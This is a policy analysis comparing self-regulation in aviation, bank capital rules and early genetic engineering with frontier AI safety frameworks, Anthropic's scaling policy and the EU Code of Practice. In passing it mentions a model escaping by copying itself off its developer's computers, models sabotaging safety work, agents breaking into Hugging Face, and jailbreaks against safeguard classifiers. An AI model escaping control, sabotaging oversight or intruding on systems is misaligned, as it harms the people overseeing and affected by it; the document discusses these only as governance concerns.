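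The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information, and requires the FAA to check assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates decisions on critical new features. The law also allows larger fines for putting undue pressure on employees who do the FAA's work, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. An expert panel that the law required made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA accepted them all, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

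Problems remain after the reform. The Department of Transportation OIG lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as still open, including one to update the rule on changed designs. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. That October, the OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found those processes ineffective. The report focused on manufacturing, where defects can make an aircraft unsafe even if its design is sound.

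### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders would lose before its depositors and other creditors lost anything. In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed on a minimum for international banks:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

A bank calculated its risk-weighted assets by multiplying each asset by a weight from a short official list. The weight was zero for loans to the governments of most rich countries, 50 percent for home mortgages and 100 percent for loans to companies. A $100 million loan to any company therefore required $8 million of capital, whether the company was thriving or close to bankruptcy. A bank could sell its safest company loans, keep its riskiest ones and still meet the ratio.

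The Committee responded with Basel II, published in 2004. It kept the 8 percent ratio but let banks that had their supervisors' approval calculate many of the weights from their own estimates. The most important estimate was the probability that a borrower would default within a year. An official formula converted these estimates into a capital requirement meant to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand.

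Suppose two banks each lend $100 million to the same company. One estimates a 1 percent chance of default and the other 0.25 percent. To comply with the same 8 percent rule, the first bank needs about $7.4 million of capital and the second about $4 million, under the formula's standard assumptions about the loan's length and the losses after a default.

Banks also influenced the formula. In 2003, for example, the Committee accepted their argument that the formula should cover only unexpected losses. Ranjit Lall, in *From Failure to Failure* (2012), argues that large international banks shaped Basel II to suit themselves because they had early access to its drafters. Kevin Young's *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (2012) examined the lobbying more closely and found that regulators often rejected the banks' requests. It is therefore uncertain how much the banks influenced the text, but it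 did give them control over the measurements.

In 2013 the Basel Committee published a test of how much banks' risk measurements differed. It asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans to governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed on how risky they were. If a typical bank reported a capital ratio of 10 percent, these differences alone could move an outlier's ratio to 8 or 12 percent. Twenty-two of the 32 banks stayed within one percentage point of the 10 percent benchmark.

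Honest banks could disagree this much, especially since few of these borrowers had ever defaulted. Other studies give more reason to suspect self-interest. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), by Matthew Plosser and João Santos, compared American banks that had lent to the same borrower through a shared loan. Banks with less capital tended to report a lower probability of default, and the difference across a bank's portfolio could reach one percentage point.

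*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, found that actual default rates on loans exceeded German banks' predictions by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The banks also charged higher interest on loans they had assessed with their own models than on comparable loans under the simpler rules, although the models assigned them lower risk weights. This suggests that the banks knew the loans were riskier than they had told their supervisors.

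A bank can also change its model. In January 2012 JPMorgan adopted a new one that roughly halved the measured risk of a trading portfolio in its London office, according to a 2013 US Senate report. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

Regulators responded by limiting how far the models could reduce a bank's required capital. In 2010 the Committee agreed on a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3 percent of a bank's total exposures, with no adjustment for risk. In 2017 it added a floor that keeps a bank's total risk-weighted assets at or above 72.5 percent of what the official weights would give. If all of the second bank's loans resembled the one above, the floor would raise its required capital from $4 million to $5.8 million for each $100 million of loans. The leverage ratio would require only $3 million, so it would not raise the requirement further.

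The Committee also barred banks from using their most flexible models for loans to large companies and other banks, where defaults are too rare for good data. Banks can still use many of their own estimates, so regulators still accept that banks know more about their borrowers. The European Union began to phase in the floor only in 2025, 21 years after the Committee published Basel II.

### Biologists who wrote their own rules

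Genetic engineering began without a numerical safety standard. By 1973 researchers could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, usually a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* called K-12. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

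About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They had almost no evidence of how dangerous it was. In their published statement, the organisers therefore matched four levels of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, and recommended that researchers not yet attempt a few kinds of experiment. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, or biological, meaning bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

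The participants had a professional interest in the outcome, since many wanted to get back to work. Lawyers at the meeting told them they could be sued if someone fell ill, which helped persuade reluctant scientists to accept strict rules. Senator Edward Kennedy later complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private.

An advisory committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the Asilomar proposals into guidelines. Dozens of biologists protested that the first draft was weaker than what Asilomar had recommended. The committee tightened the draft, and NIH issued the final guidelines in June 1976. They defined four grades of laboratory, P1 to P4, and three grades of weakened bacteria, EK1 to EK3.

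Researchers could trade physical containment for biological containment. To insert random pieces of primate DNA into *E. coli*, for example, they needed either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with the even weaker EK3 bacteria. The guidelines required that no more than one in 100 million EK2 bacteria be able to perpetuate the inserted DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. Scientists could measure this rate, and the microbiologist Roy Curtiss and his colleagues spent more than a year developing a strain that met the requirement. But no measurement showed that one in 100 million was the right limit, or that a higher grade of laboratory made up for a lower grade of biological containment.

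In 1977 Curtiss, who had favoured strict rules, wrote to NIH that K-12 seemed unable to cause disease even when it carried foreign DNA. NIH scientists tested the main fear by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria in a high-security laboratory. They reported in 1979 that mice given the living bacteria did not become infected. NIH relaxed the guidelines from January 1979, and by the early 1980s most work with K-12 needed little more than ordinary laboratory precautions.

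In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright doubts that evidence alone explains this change. She argues that biologists concentrated on whether K-12 could start an epidemic, which it probably could not, and gave less attention to risks for laboratory workers and to other organisms. Biologists also wanted to prevent Congress from passing a stricter law, and companies were growing interested in the technology. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 but passed none of them.

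Despite Wright's objection, the mouse experiment still counts as evidence, because it could have shown the danger to be real. But it tested only one virus in one kind of bacterium, while NIH relaxed the rules for many kinds of work. Generalising from it was partly a judgement, and people who wanted looser rules had a large part in making that judgement. Researchers have since used these methods very widely for decades without causing a known epidemic, which suggests that the early fears about K-12 were overstated.

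The NIH guidelines were binding only on institutions that took NIH money and were voluntary for companies. Other authorities filled some of the gap. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused the higher-risk work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of non-expert residents to review it. The panel heard from scientists on both sides and recommended that the research go ahead with extra safeguards. The council adopted those safeguards in 1977. Non-experts were therefore able to bargain over the rules once both sides had to explain their positions.

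### How far the comparisons fit frontier AI

| Field | Fixed at the start | Left to the regulated | Nearest equivalent in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | How often a catastrophic failure may happen | Rating the severity of a failure and showing that it is rare enough | A developer deciding whether its model has reached a capability threshold |
| Banking | The ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets | Estimating the risk of each loan | A developer running and scoring its own dangerous-capability tests |
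| Genetic engineering | Nothing | Proposing the levels of containment | A developer writing its own safety framework |

The aviation comparison works best for classification. A developer that judges its model to be just below a capability threshold avoids the safeguards required above it, much as Boeing's rating of MCAS avoided the strictest limit. In both cases, an outsider who checks only whether the company met the requirements for its chosen category won't find out whether it chose the right category, which matters more.

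The comparison with AI is much weaker for the methods that made airliners reliable. A new AI model can appear within months of the last one, with abilities the last one lacked, so it resembles Concorde more than a new version of a familiar airliner. Heavy use of popular models exposes common faults quickly, but not rare ones. Accident investigators can usually recover a flight recorder, whereas the police might never learn that an attacker had used an AI model.

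*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) notes that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. It recommends drawing on the industry's expertise while independently verifying its safety claims, an approach it calls "trust but verify". The FAA had the legal power to verify Boeing's work on MCAS, but it had too few experienced specialists and did not know that the system had changed. An AI regulator would therefore need technical staff and a rule requiring developers to report changes, as well as a right to inspect.

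An AI regulator could copy two tools from banking. The first is to have several developers and outside evaluators test the same models, as the 32 banks assessed the same loans. If they agreed on which models were more dangerous but not on how dangerous they were, the same threshold would mean different things at different companies. The second is to set a floor by requiring certain safeguards for every model trained with more than a given amount of computation, even if the developer's own tests were reassuring. A developer could not avoid the floor by changing how it scores its tests, because that would not change the amount of computation used in training.

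Enough borrowers default each year for bank supervisors to see which banks were too optimistic, whereas AI regulators have no such record of catastrophes by which to judge frontier developers. Lending to large borrowers is a closer parallel. Those borrowers rarely defaulted, and the Basel Committee eventually decided that banks' most flexible models were not reliable enough to use for them.

Early genetic engineers, like experts in frontier AI, raised the alarm about their own work before any known disaster. But NIH could withdraw a laboratory's funding, whereas private investors pay for most frontier AI. Commercial interests were also much weaker at Asilomar. Genentech, the first company built around the new methods, did not exist until 1976.

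The biologists could also keep their bacteria in a sealed laboratory while they tested whether the danger was real. AI developers can test a model before release too, but they earn money by giving large numbers of people access to it, so further testing delays that income. NIH could begin with strict rules and relax them partly because waiting mainly hurt researchers' careers and grants. If a government tried the same with frontier AI, companies would have to forgo revenue, which would give them a strong reason to argue that there was already enough evidence to relax the rules.

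## How company safety policies became the first draft of public standards

Like the early genetic engineers, frontier AI developers wrote the first rules for their own work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories now use instead of P1 to P4. By the end of 2025, the main elements of such policies had appeared in an international agreement, in the EU's Code of Practice, and in state laws in California and New York.

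### From one company's policy to law

Anthropic, the first company to try METR's idea, wanted its approach to be "exportable". *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, in The Indian Express, quotes the company recalling its hope that policies like its own would become voluntary industry standards or inform AI laws. Lindblom would have called this a prior decision, because Anthropic acted first and left others to adapt.

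OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and define thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

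CSIS thinks the Seoul text probably came from negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit. The companies gave governments a public promise but kept the right to choose their own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, names six signatories that had still not published the framework they promised, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI.

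In 2025 California made the promise a legal duty with SB 53, which requires a large developer to publish a framework describing, among other things, how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The EU's code requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. METR prints both provisions beside the company policies, which they clearly resemble. Both provisions let the developer choose the threshold.

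SB 53 also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This gives lawyers a reason to remove any promise their company might break. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) leaves legal requirements that go beyond the policy to separate documents. A company can therefore put its ambitions in one document and its enforceable promises in another.

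### One threshold, from test to safeguard

Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. Its first threshold covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use known types of chemical and biological weapons, with the potential for catastrophic damage.

Anthropic starts by testing what a model can do. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, it ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested whether the model could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and used LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

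Someone has to interpret the results of safety tests. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough below the capability threshold, so an unclear result counted against the model. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it applied its ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them.

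The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for weapons-related content. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways around the classifiers) and protects the model's weights from theft.

The company must then judge whether these safeguards are good enough. Version 3.4 recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic gathers evidence for this by attacking its own safeguards. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bounty programme combined. In October it reported that an automated system had met the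 goal, based on a comparison with bounties run between April and September. This is a demanding test of the company's own attackers, but it does not measure how often real attackers would succeed.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision and report it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic uses "significantly" to describe both the help that triggers the safeguards and the risk that may remain after them, but gives no number for either.

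Companies also use different baselines. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares a team using the new model with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, whereas OpenAI's threshold for novices uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline.

### What the texts have in common

METR's comparison of twelve company policies covers nine elements. Most of the policies include safeguards and thresholds, and all twelve describe some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only seven commit the company to bringing out a model's full abilities during tests, although underestimating those abilities makes every later step unreliable. The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

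CSIS found four measures shared by company policies, laws and international texts: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk reduction. It attributes the agreement to a "complex coevolution" in which governments and companies responded to each other from late 2023 to 2025. Regulation imposed costs on companies, but they also needed public trust.

CSIS doubts that the agreement comes from a "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread abroad because companies and other governments adopt them. It points out that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was influential before the EU had settled its own rules. The order accounts for the use of a computation threshold in so many texts, but it accounts less well for the safety frameworks, because Anthropic had published its policy six weeks before the order.

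CSIS also calls the most widely accepted measures the "minimum common denominator" for the parties involved. The failed measures support this description. American legislators proposed a power to shut models down and a duty to withhold models that were too dangerous, then dropped both. The bills that became law were mostly those closest to what companies already did.

### Why the texts agree

One possible reason is that companies and governments separately discovered what works. This is plausible for protecting model weights, because computer security is an established field with its own methods. SaferAI gave the best company commitments on protecting weights 74 percent against its criteria, compared with 40 percent for the best on safeguards against misuse.

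There is little evidence that companies discovered the rest of the standards. They adopted capability thresholds before anyone could observe whether the thresholds prevented disasters. When Anthropic learned from experience, it often moved away from its original design. It gave up a fixed safety margin between a model's capabilities and the next threshold because the science could not support a precise figure. It later stopped listing specific controls for future levels because it found such lists too rigid.

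Copying explains the policies' common structure better than independent work does. Established risk management starts from a tolerable level of risk, but most company policies start from capability thresholds, as METR's proposal and Anthropic's first policy did. Companies working independently from the older literature would probably have started from the risk. Even thezvi, a critic of Anthropic, credits the company in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks.

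The companies did not copy everything, however. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works out how a model could lead to them. Cohere excludes the risk of AI acting autonomously because it considers the research immature. All twelve companies also signed the Seoul summit's commitments, and nine of them published their policies only afterwards. They were partly keeping a common promise, so their agreement counts for much less than twelve independent judgements would.

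Individual experts such as Bengio and Bommasani also carried ideas from place to place. CSIS found that state legislators had coordinated their efforts and that many of the same civil society groups, in some cases with the same funders, had worked on both American bills and the European code. Some organisations that assess companies also helped develop company safety frameworks. METR proposed the frameworks and now compares them, and SaferAI helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write a framework that SaferAI's researchers later ranked third of twelve.

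Shared authorship cannot explain which ideas survived, though. Bengio argued that companies should not "grade their own homework", yet California and New York removed mandatory outside evaluation from their bills. If the experts had controlled the result, their stronger proposals should have lasted longer. The best explanation is that the list of measures came from an early text and a small circle of people, and bargaining then removed many that developers would not accept.

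### What the policies commit companies to

In December 2025 SaferAI's researchers scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. A framework scored 0 on a criterion it did not mention and 100 if it met the highest standard, and firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may").

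| | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Median of the twelve | 18% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% |
| Best existing commitment on every criterion | 54% |

The last row is an imaginary company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. It would score three times the median, so missing science cannot explain all the low scores. The gap was widest in governance, where the imaginary company would score 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Other industries have long used internal auditors and risk committees, and AI developers could do the same. In risk analysis, even the imaginary company would score only 39 percent, which suggests good methods may not exist yet.

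The scores measure promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Companies outside the leading five had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. They may have better ideas, or they may find strict promises easy to make because their models are unlikely to reach the thresholds. The researchers also took the criteria from mature industries, so they expected a young industry to score low.

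Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost points. xAI's February 2025 draft had specific capability thresholds, which the final version in August omitted. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded the draft's limits. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for automated research as substantially faster progress, such as twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The revised threshold is progress faster than "historical rates", which is harder for outsiders to check. The researchers could not tell whether the companies had learned something or weakened their commitments, because neither had explained its changes clearly.

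### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several companies have written clauses that make their safeguards depend on what their competitors do. SaferAI's researchers quote three of these clauses, and OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar one.

| Company | How rivals affect its safeguards |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | It may justify a release by how little risk its model adds compared with competitors' models |
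| Meta | Its threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a threat |
| OpenAI | It may relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but must announce this and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | It might lower safeguards if a rival lacked them, but would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |

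These clauses have a sensible basis. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models and an attacker needs only one. If four of them install good filters, the attacker uses the fifth, and the risk hardly falls. But each company can truthfully argue that leaving out its own filter adds little risk as long as another company has none. If all five act on that argument, none installs a filter, even though five filters would have stopped the attacker. The argument is also weaker for some hazards, such as a model that might sabotage its own developer's safety work, because a rival's unsafe model does not make that model any less dangerous.

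Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The May 2025 version had allowed the company to release a model only if it was far enough below the policy's thresholds or had the required safeguards. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

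Anthropic's reason was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy still promises a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can greatly accelerate research, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon match it, it will wait until it can make a strong argument for safety. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. The company has promised no delay in a more likely situation, a close race with rivals whose safeguards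 are weak or unknown. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so developers' private knowledge is a problem for other developers as well as for regulators.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with published safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing itself with rivals, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

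Critics replied that people had relied on the earlier promise. thezvi gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly but argued that breaking the promise would make later coordination harder, both between companies and with governments. In a second essay, thezvi called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

How serious this objection is depends on what the promise was for. If its purpose was to reduce the total danger from AI, Anthropic has a reasonable case that pausing alone might achieve little. But if it was also meant to persuade rivals and legislators that a company could bind itself, withdrawing it undermined that aim even if the company's reasoning was sound. A rival now has less reason to believe any promise that Anthropic makes in exchange for its own.

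### When one company's precautions fail

Even a company that keeps all its promises may need help from others. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the frameworks concentrate on preventing harm within each company and neglect how organisations should work together when prevention fails. One of the paper's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but cannot improve itself. The developer, cloud companies and government agencies might all have to act, and they might not have discussed who should do what before the crisis began.

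Mengesha thinks companies underinvest in this kind of preparation because everyone benefits from it but only those who prepare bear the cost. Vague plans also preserve a company's bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. In experiments on climate change, players who had to contribute money to avoid a disaster largely stopped cooperating when they did not know how much was needed. Developers similarly do not know at what point AI becomes catastrophically dangerous.

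Other fields have partial remedies. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear agencies share a scale for classifying accidents. For AI, Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file what they would do in a given emergency and what would trigger that response, and the filings would be checked for gaps and conflicts. Participants could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as they had said.

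The proposal is untested, and the plans in the registry might be as vague as current frameworks. The bonds address this in principle, but someone would have to decide whether a trigger had occurred, often using information only the developer has. Still, the problem is real. A failure at one company became an emergency at another when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four months after the paper appeared.

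Mengesha regards Anthropic's old clause about rivals as close to the right kind of mechanism, because it was public and stated how the company would respond to others. But it only allowed the company to relax its safeguards.

### A threshold crossed and a voluntary delay

In November 2026 Anthropic reached the threshold that matters most for its promises about rivals. A model, or the company's overall progress, crosses it if AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, more computation and better methods together normally amount to a ninefold increase in scale in a year. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold increase.

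Anthropic had revised this threshold in April and again in July. The July version clarified that AI could greatly speed up research without crossing the threshold if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace steady. The company acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

On 10 November the company told investors that it had met the threshold, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A document dated 9 November said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Because the decision rested partly on a forecast, an outsider could not have confirmed it by testing the model.

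For a company at this threshold, version 3.4 lists security research, comprehensive records of AI development and outside review of risk reports, but no automatic pause. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models and introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

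Anthropic's delay counts against the suspicion that, once it had dropped its promise, it would do nothing that interfered much with its business. But the company alone decides when it has done enough to resume training, and its rivals promised nothing in return. In the same announcement, reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called for slowing AI development by blocking any company from training or releasing models that cross certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic had dropped its own promise to follow that rule nine months earlier.

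## How the European Union's Code of Practice was drafted

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, turned several of the promises in such policies into legal duties, but in very general terms. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code of Practice to spell out what developers must do. They published three drafts before the final text in July 2025, so outsiders can see how individual clauses changed.

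### Why the Act left the detail to a code

Article 55 of the Act applies to models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Developers must evaluate these models using protocols "reflecting the state of the art", assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models adequately secure. The article doesn't specify which tests to use or what level of risk is too high.

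EU product law often works this way. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the Act is a product-safety law that relies heavily on harmonised standards, the operational rules that European standards bodies write to help companies comply. No such standard existed for frontier models, and the duties were set to apply from August 2025. Article 56 therefore provided for a code of practice to serve until a standard was ready. The Commission can also update a code more easily than Parliament and the member states can amend a law.

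The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, Parliament wanted binding rules, while France, Germany and Italy argued in November 2023 for self-regulation through codes of conduct. The Act combined binding duties with a voluntary code. Its general wording is thus partly the result of a political bargain that left the harder questions for the negotiations over the code.

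### Thirteen experts and about 1,000 participants

The Commission's AI Office chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, and they were not allowed to have a financial interest in the outcome. They led four working groups: transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. The nine who led the last three groups wrote the chapter on safety and security.

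They were independent of the companies, but several already had firm views on the subject. Besides Bengio and Bommasani, these included Markus Anderljung, who had worked on both the 2023 proposal for frontier regulation and the 2024 paper on risk thresholds.

The chairs began in October 2024 with 427 responses to a public consultation. They published the first draft on 14 November and gave participants two weeks to comment. The second draft followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. Surveys on the first two drafts received 354 and 336 responses. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), around 1,000 stakeholders took part, including representatives of the member states. The European Commission (2024) reported that the chairs also presented their work to the AI Board, where the 27 governments are represented,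 and to a working group of the European Parliament.

The chairs also held separate workshops for developers. In March 2025 the Commission announced more of these for the last round, and said the chairs also planned separate workshops for civil society groups and companies that build on the models. The final text appeared on 10 July, ten weeks after the deadline in the Act.

The safety chapter shrank from 19 commitments in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text. The chairs merged many of them, so the count alone is a poor measure of how strict the chapter is. The table shows how three provisions changed in substance.

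| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks every signatory must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Four, without discrimination | The same four |
| Third-party evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only for models that may add new risk, or where the developer lacks expertise | Exemptions harder to claim | Required, with two exceptions |
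| Acceptable level of risk | Developer sets tiers, one of them "intolerable" | Developer sets tiers, on a shared scale where possible | Developer sets tiers, with no shared scale | Developer sets criteria and may proceed only if the model meets them |

### Large-scale discrimination leaves the list

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination as risks. The first complaint was that developers' influence had made this list too speculative. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* argued that the list over-represented remote risks because the drafters had followed definitions put forward by some large developers. Hugging Face expected this to shut out smaller companies and do little to prevent harm.

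The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) made automated research part of a broader risk, loss of human oversight. It kept discrimination as a risk but limited it to harm arising from a model's own tendencies, not deliberate misuse. The AI Office added a note that the list of systemic risks might belong in its own guidelines instead, since "systemic risk" had to mean the same thing for all companies, whether or not they signed the code.

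The third draft removed discrimination from the list of risks that developers had to assess. Beyond the four risks still on the list, they had to assess only risks that they could reasonably foresee and that were specific to a model's most advanced capabilities. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark on Fundamental Rights* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, objected that Recital 110 of the Act explicitly mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy.

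Both sides could cite the Act. The recital supports CDT's position, but Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Discrimination fits that definition poorly, because an employer can discriminate against thousands of job applicants with a simple program. Manipulation arguably fits poorly too, since governments interfered in foreign elections long before AI could help, yet it stayed on the list. The definition gave the chairs a reason to remove discrimination but did not require them to choose these four risks.

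The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), includes non-discrimination among many examples that developers must draw on when they list possible risks, along with privacy, the environment and animal welfare. A developer must consider non-discrimination and describe the process to the AI Office but, unlike with the four specified risks, may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind.

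### Third-party evaluation and its exceptions

The first draft required enough independent testing before release, by the AI Office or other evaluators, and included a question for participants about when such testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive. Some wanted stricter requirements, and others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. According to the chairs' notes on the second draft, developers worried that there were too few qualified evaluators and that the rule could become "a de facto pre-approval regime".

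The chairs responded by narrowing the duty to use outside assessors. A developer needed them only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. It could reject the assessors' recommendations if it recorded the disagreement, and it did not have to report to the AI Office until it released the model.

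The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, considered the third draft much weaker overall than the first, but noted that developers would find it harder to exempt themselves from outside assessment. Developers continued to argue that the Code should only encourage outside assessment, because Recital 114 of the Act allows internal or external testing. But the final text requires independent evaluation, even for companies with plenty of expertise, unless one of two exceptions applies.

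Under one exception, a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, may go ahead without one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. The exception responds to a real shortage of evaluators but gives developers little reason to help end it.

The other exception is for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The new model must score no higher than a reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and the developer must know of no other change that would materially increase the risk. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had let developers reuse an earlier risk analysis only for a model derived directly from one that had passed the Code's full process, and the chairs warned that a broad definition could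 open "a big loop-hole".

The final definition is broader. The new model does not have to be derived from the reference model, and a model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if it did not go through the process, as long as nothing suggests that its risks are unacceptable. This helps a developer that releases a cheaper model no more capable than its last one, but it should not help with a model that advances the frontier, because that model's scores would be too high.

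The final text also requires developers to give outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. Developers can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

The chairs' first draft, in November 2024, required each developer to sort dangerous capabilities into tiers of severity. The chairs hoped that agreed tiers might already exist, and asked participants whether there was "already a nascent standard or a consensus forming" on what the tiers should be.

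The second draft came closest to a common limit. Each developer would still define an unacceptable tier for every risk, but would, "where possible", use "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". Developers would also follow any AI Office guidance on choosing an unacceptable level, which would have let a public body influence the limit directly.

The third draft dropped the shared scale because, the chairs explained, it contradicted companies' freedom to define tiers in different ways. They had a point, because a company that defines its tiers by what a model can do and one that defines them by expected deaths have no common scale. But the chairs could have resolved the contradiction by limiting that freedom instead. The final text did limit it, by requiring all tiers to refer to model capabilities, but did not restore the shared scale.

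Under the final text, developers must write their acceptance criteria into their safety frameworks in advance. For each specified risk, they must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also justify the tiers and add a safety margin for testing errors and safeguard failures. If the risk is not acceptable by these criteria, they may not develop, sell or use the model until they have reduced the risk.

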